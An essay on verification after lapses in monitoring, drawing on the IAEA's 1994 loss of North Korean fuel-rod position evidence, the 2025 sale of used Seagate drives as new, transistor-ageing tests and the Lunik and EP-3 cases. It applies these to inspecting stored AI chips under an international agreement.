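The IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges, but it kept a good count of North Korea's fuel rods in 1994. It still lost the evidence it most wanted there, because that evidence depended on where each rod had been in the reactor.

The objects counted were fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. The reactor started up in 1986 and burned natural uranium in channels through a stack of graphite, which slows neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Plutonium forms in this fuel. To use it in a bomb, a state has to take the rods out and reprocess them, which means dissolving them and separating the plutonium chemically. Governments wanted to know whether North Korea had reprocessed fuel on a large scale before inspectors first arrived in 1992.

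### The first declaration

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the agency its first inventory. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel only once at Yongbyon's reprocessing plant, in 1990, using damaged rods from the reactor. Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that these rods held about 130 grams of plutonium and that North Korea said it had recovered 90 grams. This is far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

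Inspectors checked this account by wiping surfaces inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle fresh plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so inspectors could use the ratio of the two to calculate how long ago the plutonium was purified. If x is the amount of americium-241 and y the amount of plutonium-241 remaining, the time in years is t = −ln(y / (x + y)) / 0.053. A sample in which a tenth of the plutonium-241 has decayed is about two years old. The IAEA's results pointed to separate batches purified in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

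Two other results conflicted with the declaration. The plutonium left in the waste had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea presented, so the two had probably not come from the same rods. The mix also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher power, than North Korea said. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had contaminated the newer waste, and that the agency had ignored variations within the reactor. Cleaning solvents could in theory have distorted the americium dates, but samples from places where nobody had used solvents were inconsistent in the same way.

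These tests showed that the declaration was probably wrong, but not by how much. The extra plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said only that the agency could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The agency asked to sample two suspected waste stores, which North Korea had camouflaged shortly before inspections began. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

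### How a rod's position shows its history

The remaining evidence was in the reactor. American intelligence knew that North Korea had shut it down for about 70 days in 1989. That was long enough to replace at least half the fuel, and perhaps all of it. North Korea said it had removed only the damaged rods and that nearly all the original fuel was still there.

The longer and harder a rod has run, the more of its uranium has split. A rod's burn-up is the energy it has produced per tonne of fuel. Splitting uranium leaves caesium-137, a radioactive isotope that emits gamma rays, and inspectors can estimate burn-up by measuring those rays without cutting the rod open. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) cites a specialist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, as saying that the error would have been under 5 percent with good calibration data.

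Inspectors can tell little from a burn-up reading about how long a rod was in the reactor unless they also know its position in the core. Fuel at the centre burns several times faster than fuel near the edge, so a rod with a low reading could have spent eight years at the edge or a much shorter time in the middle. With readings from known positions, inspectors could map burn-up in three dimensions and compare the map with North Korea's account.

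If North Korea had replaced only the damaged rods in 1989, the map would show a smooth decline from the centre outwards, broken by sudden drops where newer rods sat among old ones. If it had replaced a larger part of the core, there would be many more breaks. If it had replaced everything, all the rods would be equally old and the map would have no breaks, which would contradict North Korea's claim that it had replaced only the damaged rods.

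The reactor could hold about 8,000 rods, and in 1994 it held about 7,700. Each rod was half a metre long, and they were stacked up to ten deep in 812 channels. The IAEA wanted about 300 of them, from positions it would choose. Even a random sample of that size would probably have included about a dozen newer rods if North Korea had replaced as few as 300.

### The unloading in May and June 1994

In April 1994, North Korea announced that it had shut down the reactor to change the fuel. On 12 May it told the IAEA that unloading had begun, without the measures the agency had requested. It had earlier said the job would take two months, but it used a new, faster machine and worked around the clock, and most of the fuel was out by 15 June.

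Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, wrote to the United Nations on 27 May that almost half the fuel was out of the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) quotes his warning that the chance to select rods and set them aside "will be lost within days". Three days later, the UN Security Council urged North Korea to unload the reactor in a way that kept the measurements possible. North Korea continued unloading, and on 2 June Blix told the Council that the agency's ability to determine whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in the past had been "seriously eroded".

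North Korea denied that it had destroyed anything. It claimed a "unique status" because it had only suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. It said this meant inspectors could maintain continuity of knowledge of its current fuel but could not select rods to investigate the past. The safeguards agreement, which was still in force, offered little basis for this distinction, but North Korea used it to allow extensive monitoring of its current stock while blocking any check of the fuel's history.

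It offered another method, described in the IAEA's *Communications dated 27 and 28 May 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). Operators would put 40 rods from four channels into each basket and record which channels they came from and where the basket stood in the storage pond. After the political dispute was over, inspectors would measure gamma rays at the top and bottom of every rod. They would compare the readings with a calculation of how neutrons had been distributed in the reactor to work out where each rod had been.

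Blix rejected this. North Korea's own protest, which its UN ambassador forwarded to the Council (Pak (1994), in *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*), quotes him as saying that later measurement would have "no practical value". His reasons were that the operators' records could not be verified and that nobody would be able to reconstruct how the rods had been arranged in the core.

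The proposed method was also partly circular. To calculate how neutrons had been distributed, inspectors would need to know how the reactor had run since 1986, which was what they were trying to find out. North Korea had said the core burned unevenly in its early years, but had never provided operating records to prove it.

Blix may have overstated the loss, but the IAEA had good reason not to rely on the basket records. If the records were honest, they narrowed each rod's position to four of 812 channels, which might have been enough for a rough map. North Korea said IAEA inspectors had confirmed the records every day. But Christensen and colleagues write that the inspectors could only watch, with no way to link individual rods to positions in the core, and that the operators seemed to be hiding those positions deliberately. Unloading had also started without the measures the IAEA had requested.

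### Two histories for the same fuel

By late June the rods were in the pond under IAEA surveillance. Inspectors could count them, measure their radiation and make sure that none were removed. They could also estimate the plutonium inside, which Albright put at 25 kilograms, give or take 8. The rods were later sealed in cans using American equipment, and the agency monitored them until the arrangement with North Korea collapsed around the end of 2002.

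None of this showed whether the rods were the reactor's first load of fuel or its second. Albright's middle estimate of their burn-up corresponds to about 1,200 days at full power. The first load would have reached that level if the reactor had run at full power for about 40 percent of the time since 1986, and a second load would have reached it if the reactor had done so for about 65 percent of the time since 1989. Both are plausible, especially as the reactor ran badly at first and better later.

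| Evidence | Available after June 1994? |
|---|---|
| Number of rods unloaded | Yes |
| Plutonium now in those rods | Yes, by estimate or measurement |
| Reliable position of each rod in the core | No |
| Whether North Korea replaced the core in 1989 | Not from the rods alone |

Governments could still use the count and the plutonium estimate to judge how much plutonium North Korea could extract if it broke its promise to leave the fuel alone. Albright estimated that this was enough for four or five weapons.

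### The graphite and other surviving evidence

The reactor's neutrons had also changed its graphite, which had been in place since the start, whatever had happened to the fuel. Graphite contains traces of boron and titanium, and neutrons gradually alter the proportions of their isotopes. Scientists can drill small samples from a few hundred points, measure the isotopes and calculate how many neutrons have passed through the graphite over the reactor's life. From this they can estimate the total plutonium the reactor has made. A test at a British reactor was accurate to within 1 to 5 percent.

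In 1994, investigators could have subtracted the plutonium in the pond from that lifetime total. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a full first core removed in 1989 would have held 8.8 kilograms, and the fuel unloaded in 1994 would have held 27.7. If North Korea had replaced the core, the graphite would have indicated about 36.5 kilograms. A 5 percent error on that total is under 2 kilograms, so the missing core should have been detectable even with some error in measuring the rods. The method could not have detected an extra 100 grams, but that was not the main worry.

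Decades after the method was proposed, no one has used it at Yongbyon, as far as the public record shows. It requires drilling into the reactor to take samples, which needs North Korea's consent. *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang, 2011) explained how the method could check North Korea's June 2008 declaration once samples were available. Ten years later, *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) still presented it as a way to set a baseline for disarmament.

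Waiting has made the result harder to interpret because the reactor has since burned more fuel, including two loads that Christensen and colleagues estimate at 14.6 and 12.3 kilograms of plutonium. Measuring the graphite would now give a total for all the loads. To work out what happened in 1989, investigators would need reliable figures for all production since then, much of which took place without IAEA safeguards.

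The suspected waste stores might also have settled the question, since reprocessing a whole core leaves far more waste than reprocessing a few damaged rods. The Agreed Framework, a deal between the United States and North Korea in October 1994, froze the plutonium programme but postponed a full investigation of the past until two new power reactors were well under way. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, says this meant a wait of at least five to seven years. In his view, the United States had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as it separated no more. That was probably the right priority, since the fuel in the pond held far more plutonium than the missing core could have. But the inspections had still not begun when Albright (2000) looked back on the deal in *Presentations by David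 Albright*, and the deal collapsed before they could begin.

### From "one or two weapons" to "two or more"

While inspectors argued about rods, American officials had to estimate how much plutonium North Korea might have. According to a CIA assessment leaked in 1993, there might be enough for one or two weapons. That December the defence secretary, Les Aspin, said on television that the 1989 shutdown might have yielded enough for one bomb, "maybe a bomb and a half at the outside, perhaps".

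For his estimate, Albright assumed that North Korea had removed between half of the core and all of it, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel, and that the plant had recovered 90 percent of the plutonium. He used about 0.28 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of fuel, as the IAEA's samples suggested.

| Fuel removed in 1989 | Plutonium in the fuel | Plutonium recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged rods only, as declared | 0.13 kg | 0.09 kg |
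| Half the core | about 7 kg | about 6 kg |
| The whole core | about 14 kg | about 13 kg |

The phrase "one or two weapons" describes only the lower two rows. North Korea had had time to remove half the core, but no measurement had shown that it did. If its declaration was roughly right, it did not have enough plutonium for a weapon. Albright himself cautioned that the estimates might be high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who had guessed too low. The three dates in the samples and the camouflaged waste stores still made a fairly strong circumstantial case for a large removal.

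The wording later became stronger. In 1994 Albright concluded that North Korea might have separated up to 13 kilograms of plutonium, enough for "one and perhaps two nuclear weapons". In 2013 Christensen and colleagues wrote that it might have had as much as 14 kilograms, enough for "two or more nuclear bombs". The amounts are almost the same, and no inspection in between had settled what happened in 1989. The wording probably differs because the two estimates assumed different amounts of plutonium per bomb. Albright allowed up to 10 kilograms to cover losses in manufacture. A reader who saw only the two phrases could easily mistake the later one for a sign of new evidence. Both estimates also cover only plutonium, and having enough plutonium is far from having a working bomb. In 1994 the CIA could neither confirm nor deny that North Korea had a nuclear device.

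The estimate became less important once North Korea had reprocessed the fuel from the pond. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* put the country's total separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kilograms, enough for at least half a dozen weapons. Christensen and colleagues think North Korea's 2008 declaration of about 30 kilograms seems to support the theory that it removed the whole first core. The support is weak because, by their own figures, the fuel unloaded in 1994 held almost that much plutonium. A later study, *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, still lists as uncertain how much fuel North Korea unloaded and reprocessed in the reactor's first years.

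### Arrangement as evidence in a chip store

An AI chip's place in a rack and its connections to other chips are the equivalent of a fuel rod's position. Switched-off chips in storage do not need the fast links that training requires. If inspectors returned after a lapse and found cables joining chips that earlier photographs showed disconnected, they would have good evidence that someone had prepared the chips for use, even if every serial number were present. If the owner had packed all the chips into crates before the inspectors arrived, they would still find every chip, but that evidence would be gone.

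Cable layout is weaker evidence than reactor fuel because an owcan restore it. North Korea could not change a fuel rod's burn-up to match a false history, but a technician with a photograph can put a server room's cables back in a few days. Finding the original layout would therefore prove little about whether it had changed during the lapse. Seals on the cable sockets would make the layout better evidence, provided the owner could not copy or replace the seals.

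An agreement could preserve this evidence with little extra work. The register could record each chip's rack, slot and connections as well as its building, and after a lapse the agreement could require the owner to leave everything in place until inspectors had photographed it and chosen units to examine. Notice of a move would not be enough. North Korea announced the refuelling weeks in advance, and the IAEA knew exactly which evidence it was about to lose, but it had no way to stop the refuelling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make states wait for approval before moving chips, and the same rule should cover moves within a building.

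Position records would be even more valuable if chips showed measurable wear. A single worn chip might have aged before anyone registered it, but similar wear across a block of neighbouring racks would suggest that they had run as a single cluster.

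## Used hard drives sold as new, 2025: whether electronics show past use

Inspectors can check a block of racks for wear only if a month of use leaves measurable wear. Use changes the isotopes in reactor fuel, but a processor's past use shows only in its logs and the slow ageing of its circuits. In 2025, people who bought used hard drives sold as new found out how far they could trust such logs.

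### Two records in the same drive

In early January 2025, a reader whom the German technology site Heise calls Florian E. bought two 14-terabyte Seagate server drives sold as new from an online shop. The casings had small marks, but the drives' standard health record, SMART, looked normal, and both drives passed its tests. A few days later he read FARM, a second record that Seagate keeps in its server drives. It showed 10,000 hours of operation for one drive and 15,000 for the other. He ordered replacements from another dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours, or about two and a half years of continuous use.

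Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reports that Seagate confirmed SMART values can be reset and said the FARM hours were probably right. Heise ordered two drives from the second dealer without identifying itself. The dealer cancelled the order, saying a quality check had found that the drives were used.

The story came out at the end of January, according to *How to check the operating time of your Seagate HDD* (Hofer, 2025). About 50 more readers soon found that their drives were used too. Heise's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* reports that most of these drives had run for 15,000 to 36,000 hours and two for 50,000, and that some of the sellers were on Seagate's own list of official dealers. By the time of Heise's *Hard disk fraud*, almost 200 readers had come forward, and the average was around 25,000 hours. Heise thought the drives had probably come from Chinese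 farms that used them to mine Chia, a cryptocurrency that no longer earned enough to cover the electricity.

That May, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. They also found Western Digital and Toshiba drives. Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* points out that fraud with those two brands is harder to prove because their drives lack a second record that is hard to erase. Seagate drives may therefore make up most of the known cases partly because their second record made the fraud visible.

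The second record soon became unreliable. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* describes used drives on which someone had also changed the FARM total, so comparing the two totals no longer exposed them. Buyers now had to check a more obscure entry, the hours for each read-and-write head. They could also check the production date, since a new drive should reach its buyer within about six months, or look up the warranty on Seagate's website. Some drives had only a year left of a five-year warranty. The warranty record was better evidence than anything in the drive because the sellers had no access to Seagate's database.

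A device's own log is evidence only if its holder could not have changed it. Buyers knew something was wrong when the SMART and FARM totals disagreed, but matching totals proved nothing once sellers could alter both. Seagate has always been able to reset both records, and does so on the drives it refurbishes. Investigators found six men in the Malaysian workshop, and a government that wanted to hide a month of AI training could assign far more people, with better equipment.

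### What an AI chip records about itself

Data-centre chips keep several records, and the most informative are the easiest for an operator to control. The manual for NVIDIA's management software describes an accounting mode that tracks the resources each program uses. Its records would be excellent evidence of a secret training run, but the mode is optional, and an administrator can turn it off or clear them.

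Memory errors leave a more durable record. On NVIDIA chips since the Ampere generation of 2020, users cannot clear the lifetime count of memory errors with NVIDIA's software. When part of the memory fails, the chip substitutes a spare row and records the repair in permanent storage called the InfoROM, according to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* says the repair lasts for the life of the chip. Inspectors could record the number of errors and the number of repairs when a chip goes into storage. If either was higher after a gap in monitoring, someone had switched the chip on.

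An unchanged count would mean much less, because modern memory produces few visible errors. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators over two years, which found an average of 35 errors per device per month in an older type of stacked memory. At that rate, a month of use would often show in the count. Newer memory corrects many errors internally before anything outside can count them. The same paper gives a failure rate of about 90 per billion device-hours for a recent generation, though it warns that the studies behind its comparison measured different things. At 90 per billion, 390 chips running for 30 days would produce about 0.025 failures in total, so inspectors would almost certainly find nothing.

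Faults outside the memory are more common. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large American computing system with three models of NVIDIA chip, and found that the memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the hardware. But those other faults are usually found in the logs of the host computer, which the operator controls.

Even the permanent counts are protected only against ordinary users. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that NVIDIA did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical possession of the chip. An owner who kept the chips during a monitoring gap would have had that access throughout.

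A copy of the usage records kept elsewhere would be safer. In 2026 NVIDIA offered a monitoring service that streams data from customers' chips to its cloud. A chip's owner cannot rewrite data that NVIDIA has already received. But NVIDIA says customers choose whether to install the service, and they can presumably also disconnect it. If the data stops for six weeks, inspectors learn only that the connection was down. China might also be reluctant to accept an American company's records as proof in a dispute with the United States.

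### How use wears a chip

Physical ageing is harder to falsify than a log. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Over time that threshold rises, and the transistor switches more slowly.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, describe two main causes of transistor ageing. In bias temperature instability, a steady voltage traps charge in the insulating layer at the gate. Some of this charge escapes when the voltage is removed, so the damage partly reverses. In hot carrier injection, fast-moving charges lodge in the same layer each time the transistor switches, and this damage does not reverse. In a simulation of ten years of ageing in an AI accelerator design, the threshold voltage of one of the two transistor types rose by 105 millivolts, 82 of them from bias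 temperature instability, the partly reversible mechanism.

The metal wiring also wears, because current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wires. This thins the wires in places and can eventually break a connection. Heat speeds up the process, which is called electromigration. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (Vakil, Niknia and colleagues, 2020) lists electromigration among the causes of ageing but treats the two transistor effects as the main reasons that chips slow down.

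Wear is an imperfect measure of how much work a chip has done, because a transistor can be under stress while doing nothing useful. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that transistors age faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and when they spend more of their time under stress. Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay (2026), in *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients*, point out that lightly loaded parts of a chip stay cooler but can suffer more from bias temperature instability, because they stay at the same voltage for long periods.

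They also simulated two connected modules that aged at different rates. Making both modules 20 °C hotter increased the resulting timing error from 32.5 to 41.5 picoseconds. Reducing one module's activity from 50 to 10 percent changed the error by less than 2 picoseconds. If real accelerators behave similarly, a wear test would reveal more about how hot a chip had been than about how much it had computed.

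For an agreement on AI, this is a good reason to store chips unpowered. An owner can blame new wear on idling if the chips are left switched on, but has no innocent explanation for it if they were supposed to be off.

Some chips also compensate for ageing by raising their own supply voltage. This keeps their speed constant, so a simple speed test would not reveal past use. Inspectors could read the voltage setting instead, but it changes in steps. In Xie and colleagues' example, the voltage rises from 0.90 to 1.02 volts over ten years. With the 10-millivolt steps they simulate, that is about one step every ten months on average, so a month of use would often leave the setting unchanged.

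### Tests that detect recycled chips

Electronics buyers already need to recognise used chips, because dealers sometimes sell them as new. Isaka, Shintani and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection*, tested a way to detect used chips on 35 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. They set up thousands of small oscillators across each chip. An oscillator slows as its transistors age, so they compared neighbouring columns and looked for places where one had slowed more than the other.

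The team measured all 35 chips when new. They then ran nine of them at 135 °C for one to six hours, which they estimate is roughly equivalent to 3 to 18 days of ordinary use, and left them to recover for five days. The method detected eight of the nine and flagged none of the 35 fresh chips. It missed one of the two chips run for only an hour, and the team thought the other might also be hard to detect in practice.

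An older method detected none of the nine, even using all the oscillators, although it had done well in its developers' own tests. Isaka and colleagues think the rest period explains the failure, since those tests had not included one. This is discouraging for inspectors, because an owner could give chips the same rest by not using them for a week before a visit.

The results are promising but come from very few chips. With eight out of nine caught, the actual detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. With no false alarms in 35, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 10 percent. The team also reported results at the threshold that best separated the two groups, which it could choose because it already knew which group each chip belonged to.

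The method would be harder to apply to an AI accelerator. Isaka and colleagues could build their own test circuits anywhere on the chip, but the circuits of a GPU, the type of processor most used for AI, are fixed. They could also compare the part of the chip their workload occupied with unused areas next to it, but training a large model would probably use most of the processor.

### A month of use after years of service

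The chips in that experiment started out new, but many chips stored under an AI agreement would have worked in data centres for years, and old chips age more slowly. Vakil and colleagues show the threshold voltage rising steeply during the first couple of months under stress and then levelling off. In one common simplified model, this rise grows with the sixth root of time, so a month of use after three years of service adds less than 1 percent as much ageing as the first month did.

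Recent work on data-centre hardware suggests a less extreme but still small slowdown. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) assumes, from earlier measurements, that the time a GPU needs for the same work grows by 6 percent a year, or about half a percent a month if spread evenly.

Other causes easily produce differences of that size. *Guard* (2026), which draws on large training runs in production, found that overheating, unstable power and ageing can slow individual GPUs that pass the standard checks. Machines that drew 10 to 15 percent less power than average were noticeably slower, even though their clock frequencies looked normal. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes how uneven temperatures within one machine make its GPUs perform differently on identical work. None of these studies tried to estimate how long an unfamiliar GPU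 had been running, which an inspector would need to know.

Chips also vary when new, so a unit that is 2 percent slower than its neighbour may have aged or may have left the factory that way. Measuring every chip before storage would remove this problem, because inspectors could compare each chip with its own earlier reading. Vakil and colleagues describe a similar proposal, in which a chip stores the frequency of a built-in oscillator from when it was new, with a digital signature to protect against tampering. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could keep the readings themselves instead of storing them on the chip.

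The measurements before and after the gap would need the same software, temperature and voltage. The chips should also rest for several days before the first measurement. A chip measured straight after heavy work would recover a little in storage and look younger after the gap, which could hide a month of secret use.

Tee and Happel identified individual GPUs by tiny differences in timing between their processing units, using a program that takes about 2.9 seconds to run. On 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and every time when they used the better of two runs. The method needs readings from each chip in advance. Doing ten runs on each of 10,000 chips, one chip at a time, would take about 80 hours, plus the work of connecting them.

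Their program identifies which chip is present and was not designed to detect use. They still have to show that a chip's fingerprint stays stable over its working life and after transport or temperature changes. Drift would make identification harder, but it might help an inspector after a monitoring gap if running the chip changed the fingerprint in a way that transport or cold storage did not.

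### Electricity, cooling and network records

Running chips also increases a building's electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 390 chips would draw about 390 kilowatts and use about 280 megawatt-hours in 30 days. An untampered meter would show this unmistakably in a warehouse that otherwise powers only lights and alarms. In a working 10-megawatt data centre, it would be about 4 percent of the load and might be mistaken for a normal rise in workload.

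*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that patterns in power draw may distinguish developing a model from running a finished one. That requires more detailed readings than a monthly electricity bill provides.

| Record | Who controls it | Main weakness after a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Program logs on the host computer | Operator | The operator can disable or clear them |
| Lifetime memory-error count | Owner, who has the chip | A month of use may add no errors |
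| Remote monitoring by the manufacturer | Manufacturer | The owner can disconnect it |
| Site electricity and cooling logs | Operator | The operator can edit them |
| Utility's electricity records | Utility, perhaps state-owned | They miss power from an on-site generator |
| Internet traffic records | Network provider | Training traffic can stay inside the building |
| Satellite images | Foreign governments and companies | Small sites are hard to recognise |

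Satellite images are hard for the host to falsify because outsiders own the satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A group of 390 chips would draw only about one twenty-fifth of that power. If someone had run the chips elsewhere, every meter at the storage site would correctly show no use.

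Koopmanschap and Barten rely largely on the monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They point out that, as a last resort, the operator could cut power to a whole facility from one point. Permanently limiting the power supply would help even if all the monitoring later failed. A warehouse with a cable that carries only 20 kilowatts cannot run 390 AI chips. To run them, the owner would have to install a larger cable or bring in generators and fuel, and either would be more likely to have witnesses than editing a log.

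### Testing a sample of 100 chips

Suppose inspectors return to a store of 10,000 chips after a gap in monitoring, during which 390 of the chips ran (the later example of a 30-day gap explains this figure). They choose 100 chips at random and test them for recent wear. The test catches 60 percent of the used chips and wrongly flags 5 percent of the unused ones. These rates are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual rates for AI accelerators.

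On average, the sample contains 3.9 used chips, and the test flags 2.3 of them. It also flags 4.8 of the 96.1 unused chips, for a total of about 7. If none of the chips had been used, inspectors would expect 5 flags, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2, from chance alone.

The result is therefore weak evidence either way. Inspectors would get seven or more flags about 23 percent of the time even if every chip had stood idle, and five or fewer about 27 percent of the time if 390 had run. Exactly seven flags are only about 1.5 times as likely if 390 chips had run as if none had. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that 390 had run at about 59 percent.

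Testing more chips helps.

| Chips tested | Expected flags if none ran | Expected flags if 390 ran | Standard deviation if none ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 71 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 715 | 22 |

If inspectors tested all 10,000 chips, the gap of about 215 flags would be far too large for chance. But that conclusion depends on the false-alarm rate being 5 percent. If the rate were a little over 7 percent, 10,000 idle chips would also produce about 715 flags. To tell 5 percent from 7, inspectors would need to test many chips known to have been idle, far more than the 35 chips in the experiment by Isaka and colleagues. Inspectors also could not say which chips had run, because only about a third of the flagged ones would have.

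Readings taken before storage would improve the test with less work than testing the whole store. If they reduced false alarms from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, a sample of 1,000 chips would give about 28 flags if 390 of the stored chips had run and 5 if none had. Testing the whole store without earlier readings would distinguish the two cases about as clearly.

Inspectors could also use the chips' positions, since 390 chips used for training would probably have sat together. Suppose the register divides the store into 26 blocks of about 385 chips, and nearly all the used chips came from one block. Inspectors test ten chips from each block, 260 in all, and look for any block with at least four flagged chips. They would find the used block about 95 percent of the time. If the whole store had been idle, they would raise a false alarm about 3 percent of the time.

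This assumes that false alarms are scattered at random. They might cluster, because chips that shared a hot corner of a data centre could have aged alike, though readings from before storage would largely correct for that. It also assumes that the owner left the chips in place. If someone had shuffled them between racks before the inspectors arrived, each block would contain only a few used chips, and testing by block would work no better than testing at random.

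## A Soviet spacecraft borrowed and returned: designs copied without a missing item

Wear tests can detect a large group of chips that ran for weeks, but someone copying a chip's design would need only a few units and might hardly run them. If engineers had opened three chips in a store of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Around 1960 the CIA got the information it wanted from a Soviet spacecraft overnight and returned the craft by morning.

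### The Lunik on loan

The Soviet Union toured several countries with an exhibition of its industry that included a Lunik, the upper stage of a rocket built to send probes to the Moon. Sydney Wesley Finer, who was on the team that examined it, describes the operation in *The Kidnapping of the Lunik*, a declassified article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Some American analysts suspected that the spacecraft was real rather than a mock-up made for the show. After the exhibition closed in one city, intelligence officers spent about 24 hours with it and found a production model without its engine and most of its electronics. They took measurements and estimated the size of the engine, but did not copy the markings precisely enough to identify the factory that had made the spacecraft.

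The CIA therefore sent four specialists for a second look, to get factory markings from inside, according to Finer. They borrowed the Lunik on its way from the exhibition grounds to the railway, worked on it from about 7:30 in the evening until 4 in the morning, and then sent it on to the railway. From their photographs and notes, analysts identified the probable manufacturer and three suppliers of electrical parts, and learned that this was the fifth Lunik stage produced.

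The team did keep two small electrical couplings. The Soviets had meant to strip out all the electrical parts before the tour but overlooked these two, so they probably had no list that included them. A count of the exhibits would have found nothing missing. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness if it listed whole servers but not the boards and memory inside them.

Finer's evidence that nobody noticed the loan is brief. A Soviet checker at the rail yard recorded each exhibit as it arrived but had no way to contact his colleagues at the exhibition grounds, so he could not compare departure and arrival times. At 7 in the morning he found the Lunik waiting, showed no surprise, checked it in and watched it go onto a railway wagon. Finer adds that there had been no indication since that the Soviets found out.

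This is good evidence that the checker suspected nothing, but weaker evidence that no one else in the Soviet government did. Someone may have noticed a scratch or a missing coupling at the next stop and kept quiet to avoid blame. Soviet intelligence also had a reason to hide any discovery from the Americans.

Inspectors who recount AI chips after a monitoring gap are in much the same position as the checker, with every item on the list in front of them. The checker could have discovered the missing night by phoning the exhibition grounds to ask when the spacecraft left. Custody records for chips in transit therefore help only if someone independent compares the departure and arrival times.

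### The EP-3 in Chinese hands

The United States knew exactly when it lost custody of a surveillance aircraft. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then had to judge what China had learned. The Intercept's *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China* (2017) made their classified findings public.

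According to the U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, investigators removed more than 500 pieces of equipment from the aircraft and inspected about 300 for tampering. Chinese engineers had made little effort to hide some of their work, putting one piece back upside down and leaving others without screws. On some circuit boards and chips, however, signs of reverse engineering were visible only under a microscope. The investigators found no bugging devices but accepted that one could have been undetectable.

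A host could also alter the inspectors' cameras and sensors at a chip store, because it would have controlled them during the gap in monitoring. Inspectors should replace this equipment after a gap, since switching it back on would mean trusting that the host had not tampered with it.

The two computers with the most sensitive software aboard came back looking undamaged from the outside, but their disks were shattered. The crew had tried to destroy equipment before handing over the aircraft, so the investigators repeated the crew's treatment of one of these computers in a laboratory and found that it did not damage the drive. They concluded that China had copied the disks and then broken them. The test supports the claim that the crew did not break that drive, but the successful copying is only inferred from the broken disks.

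The investigators assumed the worst about anything they could not determine, namely that China would fully exploit whatever it had obtained. They rated the damage by how hard it would be to repair. "Low" meant that the United States could recover with normal effort, "medium" that recovery would need a concerted effort, and "high" that it could not recover. They rated the damage as medium for tactical eavesdropping on China and low for American eavesdropping on China overall.

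They also reported being sure about some of the items China had obtained, but less sure about computer files and personal notes, partly because they had to rely on the crew's memory. The aircraft had no sufficiently detailed inventory of its classified material, so even the worst case was partly a reconstruction. They expected it might take several years to see how China used the information, and by then China's ordinary upgrades would make the effects hard to isolate.

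Assuming the worst works well after a loss of custody because the owner can often work out what a repair would involve without knowing how much the other side learned. But how practical this is depends on the repair. Little effort is wasted if the owner changes a code that nobody copied, but it would be absurd to scrap 10,000 AI chips because someone might have opened three.

### Layout, firmware and keys

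A state might copy several things from an AI chip. The circuit layout is the physical pattern of transistors and connecting wires. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. A secret key is a number that the chip uses to prove its identity or to sign a report, so others can check who produced the report and whether anyone has altered it.

A copied layout could eventually help a state make more chips. Copied firmware is more useful for finding flaws in a chip's controls, including any that an agreement relies on for monitoring. A state with a copied key could impersonate a chip or forge its reports.

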